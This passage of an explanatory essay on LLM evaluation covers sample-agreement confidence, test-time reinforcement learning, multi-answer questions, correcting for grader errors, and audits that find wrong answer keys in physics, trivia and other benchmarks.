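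The experiment has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of the three belong to the same family. All the charts are synthetic, so the results may not hold for charts made by people. The fine-tuning result comes from one model and one training configuration, and the size of the loss varied widely between runs.

### Middling frequencies in test-time training

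Training on consensus often raises accuracy in mathematics, as it did with TTCL. TTCL builds on a simpler method, *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which rewards a response with 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) examined how often TTRL rewards wrong answers. They sampled 64 responses per problem and compared each answer's frequency with its correctness.

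Frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between could easily be either. The same pattern appeared on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, where answers that appeared at most 5 or at least 45 times out of 64 were relatively easy to classify as wrong or right.

Bayes' rule explains the pattern. The odds that an answer is correct, given its frequency x, are

(odds before seeing x) × (density of x among correct answers)/(density of x among wrong answers)

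At middle frequencies, the two densities are similar, so the last ratio is close to 1 and the frequency provides little information. Agreement can still be well calibrated there, but TTRL loses the uncertainty by turning the frequency into a label of right or wrong.

The training algorithm then makes the problem worse. TTRL uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction s of the responses match the majority answer, each of them gets a weight of

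(1 − s)/√(s(1 − s)) = √((1 − s)/s)

Each response that gives the majority answer gets a weight of 0.58 when 48 of the 64 responses agree, and 2.65 when only 8 do. Each response in the second case has more than four times the influence, even though its answer is much less likely to be correct.

The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose, called DDRL, has three parts:

1. Keep 32 of the 64 responses. Up to 16 come from the majority answer, and the rest come from the rarest answers.
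2. Give every majority response a weight of +1 and every other response a weight of −1.
3. After this training, sample 128 new responses per question and fine-tune the model on some of those that match the new majority answer.

The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 as the parts are added:

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | With part 1 | With parts 1 and 2 | Full DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
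| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.0% | 45.9% | 46.1% | 47.0% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.4% | 40.3% | 40.0% | 41.5% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 35.3% | 38.7% | 39.7% | 39.8% |

DDRL beat TTRL for all three models, but the results are weak evidence that middling frequencies were the main problem. The first part of DDRL, which follows most directly from the finding about those frequencies, noticeably helped only Llama. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the gain came from the last part, which trains on consensus again. The first part also leaves some ambiguous labels in place, because it removes answers of middling frequency only when they aren't the majority answer. If the majority answer has 20 of the 64 responses, for example, 16 of those 20 still count as correct.

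### Questions with several correct answers

The experiments so far use questions with one correct answer. When a question has several, a model can answer correctly every time and still give different answers across samples. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Out of 20 samples, 6 are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. The samples are 90% accurate, but acetaminophen has a frequency of only 0.3.

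If a model is correct with probability p and divides its correct answers evenly among m possibilities, each one appears with frequency p/m. With p = 0.9 and m = 6, each appears with frequency 0.15, so agreement can be much lower than the match rate.

The MACE benchmark contains 12,000 factual questions for measuring this effect, drawn from six domains such as awards, political offices and rivers. Equal numbers of questions have one, two, four and six correct answers. Most of the facts come from the database Wikidata, and ten experts checked them and filled in missing entries. The answer key must be complete because a correct answer missing from it would count as an error. The questions follow fixed templates, such as asking for one person who received a given award between two years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the rest of the question.

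Wang, Ni and colleagues tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on models from four families: Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Confidence from agreement | Confidence stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 92.3% |

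When a question has one correct answer, agreement among a model's samples is close to its accuracy on average. When a question has six, the model is more accurate but its agreement is much lower. Agreement drops more for bigger models, probably because they have learned more of the possible answers. From one correct answer to six, it fell by 15.4 percentage points for the 70B Llama model and by 5.6 points for the 8B one.

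The proposed correction, *Semantic Confidence Aggregation*, assigns a confidence to the whole question rather than to one answer. It starts with the probability that the model assigned to the exact text of each sampled response, which is the product of the token probabilities. It adds these probabilities within each group of responses with the same meaning, removes groups whose sum is below a threshold, and adds up the remaining sums. The total is high when a few responses account for most of the model's probability, even if they give different answers. Adding up answer frequencies instead would be uninformative, because they always sum to 1.

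Removing the threshold made almost no difference, so an evaluator can add the probabilities of all the sampled responses. The AUROC was 0.805 on single-answer questions, compared with 0.802 for ordinary agreement. It was 0.767 on a mixture of all four kinds of question, compared with 0.753 for ordinary agreement. The correction therefore recovers only part of what agreement loses on mixed questions. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks the questions, so these results don't show that a confidence of 0.8 means 80% accuracy.

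The method requires token probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide. It also can't distinguish several correct answers from several wrong ones. It would assign high confidence to a model that splits its probability between two wrong answers, each with one usual wording.

### Why agreement works better in some settings

The gap between agreement and accuracy varies widely across these studies. The agreement figure for charts is calculated from the paper's grouped results.

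| Model and questions | Average agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MACE, one correct answer | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, redrawn charts | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, GPQA | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SimpleQA | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MACE, six correct answers | 0.36 | 0.62 |

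When each question has one correct answer, whether agreement misleads depends largely on whether the model's wrong answers are scattered or concentrated, as the 1/L threshold would suggest. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question and calculated how often two wrong answers matched. For two Qwen3 models with reasoning on or off, wrong answers matched 10% to 26% of the time on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and 61% to 77% of the time on GPQA, which has four options. Guessing at random among GPQA's three wrong options would give 33%.

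Ding's correlations fit this pattern, ranging from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. But the number of options doesn't fully explain the pattern. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the Qwen3 models' wrong answers matched 59% to 77% of the time, about as often as on GPQA.

Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers match more often held in all ten comparisons, with a typical increase of about 13 percentage points. But reasoning also made errors less common, reducing the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 37% to 14%. Across the whole benchmark, answers with high agreement are therefore more likely to be right with reasoning, but on the questions the model still gets wrong, its samples disagree less, which makes the errors harder to detect.

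The choice of questions also affects how often agreement misleads. SimpleQA leaves out many questions that models answer correctly, so a higher proportion of its high-agreement answers are wrong. Agreement may therefore look less reliable on such a benchmark than it would on ordinary questions, and a confidence scale fitted to easy questions would overstate accuracy on hard ones.

When agreement is a training target, the result also depends on how much more accurate the majority answer is than a single sample. Combining answers from eight charts improved accuracy by only about six points, so the labels were not much better than the answers the model already gave. Voting can help much more on mathematics problems where the wrong answers are scattered, which may be one reason consensus training helped in mathematics and hurt on charts. The training methods also differed, since TTRL takes new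 votes as the model changes, while the chart model trained on fixed labels.

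## Audits of reference answers and graders

If the reference answer is wrong, then as the number of samples grows, the match rate converges to the chance that the model gives that wrong answer rather than to the model's accuracy.

Suppose the key lists 1.5 instead of 2 for the brick question. Five of the eight samples gave 1.5, so the match rate is 5/8, although only 2/8 are correct. A wrong key can also make a model look worse than it is. If the key lists 23 for the remainder question, the match rate falls from 6/8 to 1/8.

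### Match rates under an imperfect grader

A grader can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Let s be the chance that it accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sampled answer is correct with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected match rate, m, is

m = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05). If a model's true accuracy is p = 0.8, its expected match rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.73. A perfect model would have an expected score of 0.9, and a model that is always wrong would have one of 0.05. The grader multiplies differences in accuracy between models by s − f = 0.85, so a true gap of 10 percentage points becomes 8.5.

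The two kinds of mistake cancel when p = f/(f + 1 − s), which is 1/3 in this example. The match rate is too high for models with accuracy below this value and too low for models above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a more lenient grader with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3. This grader overstates the accuracy of every model below 75%.

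The same formula applies when the key is wrong. Then s is 0, because the grader rejects the correct answer, and f is the share of the model's wrong answers that match the key. If the key for the brick question is 1.5, five of the six wrong answers match it, so f is 5/6 and the match rate is 5/6 × 6/8 = 5/8.

### Correcting for grader errors

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (m − f)/(s − f)

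In the example, the corrected accuracy is (0.73 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.8. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

The correction needs estimates of s and f, which come from a calibration set of answers that people have also graded. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the grader must also do better than chance, meaning that s is larger than f. If s and f are close, the formula divides by a number near 0, which magnifies every error in the estimates.

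For n graded answers and a calibration set with k₁ correct and k₀ wrong answers, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + p²s(1 − s)/k₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/k₀]/(s − f)²

Sampling more answers from the model reduces only the first term. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, the 95% interval in the example is still about ±5.6 percentage points even with unlimited n. Most of that uncertainty comes from s, because most of the model's answers are correct. Splitting the 200 answers into about 169 correct and 31 wrong would narrow the interval to ±4.6 points. Lee and colleagues propose a procedure that chooses the split after a small pilot.

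*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) shows how wide the intervals can be. The difference in success rate between two experimental conditions was 11.3 percentage points using an automatic grader's scores and 3.2 points after correction. Using the scores of the study's main rater, itself a language model, the difference was 7.0 points. The 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the data could not show which condition had the higher success rate.

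The estimates of s and f must also hold for the answers whose match rate the evaluator wants to correct. Suppose two models both have p = 0.8, but the grader accepts 90% of the first model's correct answers and only 80% of the second's, because the second writes its answers in an unusual format. The expected match rates are 0.73 and 0.65. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 0.80 and 0.71, which widens the false gap from 8 to about 9 points.

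Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. With Mistral Large as the grader, s − f was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one model's error rates for both produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. The grader's error rates differed much less on mathematics questions. Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

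*Prediction-powered inference* is an alternative that does not divide by s − f. It starts with the model's accuracy on the hand-graded answers, then adjusts it using the difference between the automatic grader's match rates on those answers and on the rest. In Fiedler's simulations, it was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the grader was poor. It generally requires hand-graded answers from each model, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if those answers aren't representative. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the calibration set to have a different mix of right and wrong answers, provided s and f stay the same.

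Both methods are for averages over many questions. On a single question, a grader often repeats the same mistake. If the model always writes a correct formula in a form the grader can't recognise, s is 0 for that question even if s averages 0.9 over the benchmark. The match rate stays 0 however many samples the evaluator draws. Applying average error rates to one question can also give impossible results. If the grader in the example accepts eight answers out of eight, the corrected estimate is 0.95/0.85, or 1.12.

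### An expert audit of physics benchmarks

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked the questions, answer keys and grading of six benchmarks. The audit covered text-only questions with definite final answers. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics contain exercises and exam-style problems. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level physics).

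On HLE-Physics and the three exercise-based benchmarks, the researchers ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions and reviewed only the 250 on which the original grader rejected every attempt. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on the other two benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark, experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly. On CritPt, they reviewed 56 of the 70 challenges because the team had too few experts in some subfields.

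Reviewers first checked the question and the answer key. If either was defective, they recorded a *benchmark error*. Otherwise, they checked the model's answer. They recorded a *grader error* if the answer was correct and a *model error* if it wasn't. Each case could have only one label, so a question with a defective key counted as a benchmark error even if the model had also made a mistake.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
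|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

Of the 250 rejected questions in the first four rows, reviewers traced the problem to the benchmark in 143, the grader in 95 and the model in 12. Grader errors are unknown for the last two benchmarks because the team did not have the original verdicts for individual questions.

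Many of the grader errors came from rules that compare formulas as expressions. On a PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the key was √6P/18. These are equal, but the grader gave the answer no credit.

The benchmark errors included wrong answer keys and missing information. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between stars had −√2 as its key, but the correct answer is 2 − √2. The answer cannot be negative, because the question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. A PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving distance or timing data. A CritPt question asked for the energy of a system of interacting spins without defining the spin operators, and two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

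Physics PhD students reviewed the 250 rejected questions, and they also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and chose the same label for 71% of them. A third review settled the other 56. Most disagreements were about whether the error was in the benchmark or the grader, but on 22 questions only one of the two reviewers attributed the rejection to a model error. The final count has 12 model errors, so the third review must have decided against that label in at least ten of those 22 cases. The AI reviews may also have influenced the students, so the exact share of model errors is less certain than the finding that most rejections had other causes.

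### What the higher physics scores measure

After the review, Ansari and colleagues removed every question with a benchmark error from the first four benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, experts repaired questions where they could, by correcting the answer key or adding a missing assumption. They repaired 29 CMT-Benchmark questions and removed one, and repaired 19 CritPt challenges and removed two. Each question in these two sets had a single reviewer. The official CritPt answers are not public, so the reviewers worked out their own.

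The researchers then ran the models again and graded the answers with a language model. These are the scores for GPT-5.6-Sol:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | mean@4 before | mean@4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
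| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The earlier CritPt score is an average over five attempts that Artificial Analysis measured.

On HLE-Physics, the scores before and after the audit are averages over different sets of questions. The grader accepted an average of 95.5 out of 202 answers per attempt before the audit and 91.2 out of 116 after it. The number of accepted answers fell slightly, but the percentage rose because the audit removed 86 questions. If the model had earned no credit on those 86 questions before the audit, its earlier score on the remaining 116 would have been about 82%, which is higher than its new score.

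The selection of questions also favoured a high score. GPT-5.6-Sol had already passed 104 of the remaining 116 questions in the run that selected cases for review. Removing 86 sound but difficult questions that the model had failed would have raised the percentage in much the same way. The evidence that the removed questions were defective is therefore the reviewers' judgement, not the higher score. The researchers did calculate the final score from new answers, so it doesn't count lucky passes from the selection run.

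Removing questions based on one model's failures can also distort comparisons between models. Only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed could be removed, so any defective question that only Claude Fable 5 failed would stay. On the original HLE-Physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0%. On the reduced set, they scored 78.7% and 75.7%. This selection may partly explain the wider gap.

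The rise on PHYBench comes mostly from corrected grading. The number of accepted answers per attempt rose from 26.5 to 78.5, even though the new set has fewer questions. CMT-Benchmark gives the clearest evidence of the effect of correcting reference answers and wording, because the grader stayed the same and only one question was removed. If the model had failed that question on every attempt, its new score over all 50 questions would still be 85.5%. But the repairs changed the wording of some questions as well as the reference answers, so part of the gain may come from clearer questions.

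On CritPt, most of the difference appeared before any repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 original challenges when Ansari and colleagues ran and graded it themselves. Even if it had failed all 14 unreviewed challenges, it would have scored 66% over all 70, about twice the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis reported, so the choice of challenges can't explain the whole gap. Different keys, grading and test conditions could all have contributed, and their effects are hard to separate without the official keys. Anthropic separately audited CritPt, also found many problems, and obtained expert corrections to 31 problem statements. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on that corrected version.

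### Finding bad keys from many models' answers

Expert review is expensive, so other audits use the answers of many models to find reference answers that may be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) gave 114 models questions from seven benchmarks. Three have multiple-choice questions about facts, science or mathematics. In the other four, the model picks the best of several responses.

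*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. Land and Bikel use a version in which a model with ability θ matches the key with probability

c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The weakest models match the key with a probability close to c, and the strongest with a probability close to d. On a sound question, strong models usually match the key, so d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, they tend to give the correct answer, which doesn't match the key, so d is low.

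To find bad keys, Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag it if d = 0 explains the answers better. This test usually doesn't flag a difficult question with a correct key, because the strongest models do better on it than the others. Flagging every question that most models miss would include such questions.

The method flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong reference answer or were *subjective*, meaning that more than one answer was defensible. Of the unflagged questions, 3% had either problem. Some of the wrong reference answers came from older benchmarks that later ones copied without checking.

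The 81% figure is the *precision* of the flags, or how often a flag is right. The method flagged only 4.6% of the questions. About 708 of the flagged questions and 549 of the rest would be faulty, which is between 6% and 7% of all questions. More than 40% of the faulty questions would therefore have no flag. The overall figure does not describe any one benchmark, since the method flagged less than 1% of the GSM8K questions but 32% of one set of difficult chat comparisons.

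These rates also depend on GPT-5.4, which decided whether each key was right after reading arguments from models on both sides. Land and Bikel call its verdicts weak labels, because no one could check around 20,000 questions by hand. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, reports that the share of grading criteria classified as easy to exploit ranged from 1.6% to 41.9% across five auditing models.

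Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, used a simpler rule in an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most of their models disagreed with the key. An automated system then searched for evidence on 998 of them. It confirmed 238 wrong keys (23.8%), judged 653 flags to be false alarms and left the other 107 undecided.

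Berriche and colleagues explain that the 23.8% is also the precision of the flags. Disagreement with the key makes an error more likely, so the error rate should be higher among flagged questions than in the whole benchmark. But the audit didn't check the unflagged questions, so it can't give an overall rate. That would require auditing a random sample of all the questions.

The two figures also don't show that cybersecurity keys are better than those in the other audit, because the two teams used different rules for flagging and different systems for checking, and only the 81% includes subjective questions. The low precision in cybersecurity shows that a majority of models can be wrong about the key. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), for example, 27 of 48 runs on one problem returned the same wrong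 value, so replacing the key with the majority answer would have introduced an error.

Land and Bikel's method can make the same mistake. On a few GPQA questions, weak models guessed almost at random while strong ones chose the same plausible wrong option. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, so a person has to examine the question.

### The bias of checking only failures

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) checked the apparent errors of two models on 100 TriviaQA questions. The grader compared each answer with a list of accepted wordings, and it had rejected "Hazell" where the key said "James Hazell". In another case, the key wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, and the model had correctly said eight.

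For DeepSeek Flash, the researchers accepted four of the 14 rejected answers and removed one disputed question about the origin of French fries. The model's accuracy rose from 0.86 (86/100) to 0.909 (90/99). Accepting the four answers added 4 percentage points, and removing the question added the other 0.9. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.919 after the same kind of corrections.

These corrections also affect measured calibration. If a model gives a correct answer with confidence 0.95 and the grader rejects it, the answer looks like a confident error and adds 0.9025 to the sum behind the Brier score instead of 0.0025.

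Meyer and colleagues inspected only the answers that the grader had rejected. This kind of audit misses any wrong answer that the grader accepted, so it can raise the score but never lower it. By the earlier formula, with s = 0.9, f = 0.05 and p = 0.8, a grader marking 1,000 answers would on average accept 720 correct ones and 10 wrong ones. A perfect audit of the 270 rejected answers would find the other 80 correct answers and raise the score from 73% to 81%, which is above the true accuracy of 80%.

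If a grader accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, a perfect audit of only the answers it marked wrong gives an expected score of p + f(1 − p), where p is the model's true accuracy. The remaining error, f(1 − p), is larger for weaker models because they give more wrong answers for the grader to accept. At p = 0.3 and f = 0.05, the expected audited score would be 33.5% instead of 30%.

Some of these hidden errors occur when the model's answer matches a wrong key. On the GSM8K horse-race problem, the weaker Llama model sometimes made the same arithmetic mistake that produced the key. An audit of that model's failures would miss those answers because they were marked correct.

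Results on CMT-Benchmark suggest that audits that examine only failures often miss defective questions. Experts found benchmark errors in 30 of the 50 questions, leaving 20 sound ones. Before the audit, the grader accepted an average of 30.5 of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers per attempt, so on average at least 10.5 of the accepted answers were to defective questions. Some of those questions probably lacked an assumption that the model guessed correctly, so the accepted answer may have been the intended one. Others may have had a wrong reference answer that the model matched. The four physics audits that examined only failures left 252 accepted questions unchecked, some of which may have similar problems.

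Image classification provides a larger test, because people have relabelled all 50,000 validation images in ImageNet. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. Checking the images that every classifier gets wrong is therefore an efficient way to find bad labels. But these images make up only 3.8% of the total, so they include only about a fifth of the bad labels.

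The share of failures caused by bad keys also depends on how good the model is. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions has 50 wrong keys that the model never matches. If the model is right on half of the other 950 questions, bad keys cause 9.5% of its failures. If it is right on 95% of them, bad keys cause 51%. *KLEAR* (2026) traced 342 of 5,808 incorrect responses on Korean benchmarks, or 6%, to defective questions. The share was 57% in the four physics audits of failures, but the physics benchmarks did not necessarily have ten times as many bad questions.

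When models score near the top of the scale, a few wrong reference answers can decide their ranking. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied a test of identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence, on which the best models score about 95%. Three lexicographers independently reviewed the labels that a panel of models had found suspicious, and their majority decisions led to 211 changes and 56 removals. This is a stronger check than a single review, but it still relies on models to find the suspicious labels.

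An audit can avoid the bias by checking accepted answers too. If people grade a random sample from each group, the model's accuracy is

p = m × (share of accepted answers that are correct) + (1 − m) × (share of rejected answers that are correct)

In the example with 1,000 answers, these shares are 720/730 and 80/270, so the formula gives 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. Checkers should work out the answer themselves before they see the key or the model's response, because otherwise they may overlook a mistake that the two share.

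Checking unflagged items also shows how many defects an automated audit misses. *RealCompanion* (2026) reports an audit of 1,533 items based on real conversations, in which people read 119 items that the auditing model had not flagged and found no defective references. If those 119 were a random sample of the unflagged items, the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged items with defective references is about 2.5%, calculated the same way as for a model that fails every attempt.

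Automated audits can also cover whole benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit of 15 sets of Arabic questions by three language models. The audit removed the 5.3% of questions that all three judged flawed. One answer key gave the number of NATO members as 15, although the alliance now has 32. The audit included questions whether or not the models under test had failed them, but it could still leave in a flawed question if any one of the three judges missed the error.

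Even a careful second review may only replace one defensible reference with another. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, studied a benchmark for finding personal information in text in six languages. Experts relabelled a sample of 2,628 prompts from scratch, and their labels differed from the official ones on 22% of the prompts, often over where a name or number begins and ends. The researchers then scored two annotators' work against both references. With the new reference, the first annotator's score fell from 91.6 to 86.7 out of 100, and the second's fell from 88.8 to 86.8. The official reference had favoured the first annotator because, when the two disagreed and no one adjudicated, the software almost always kept the first annotator's labels.
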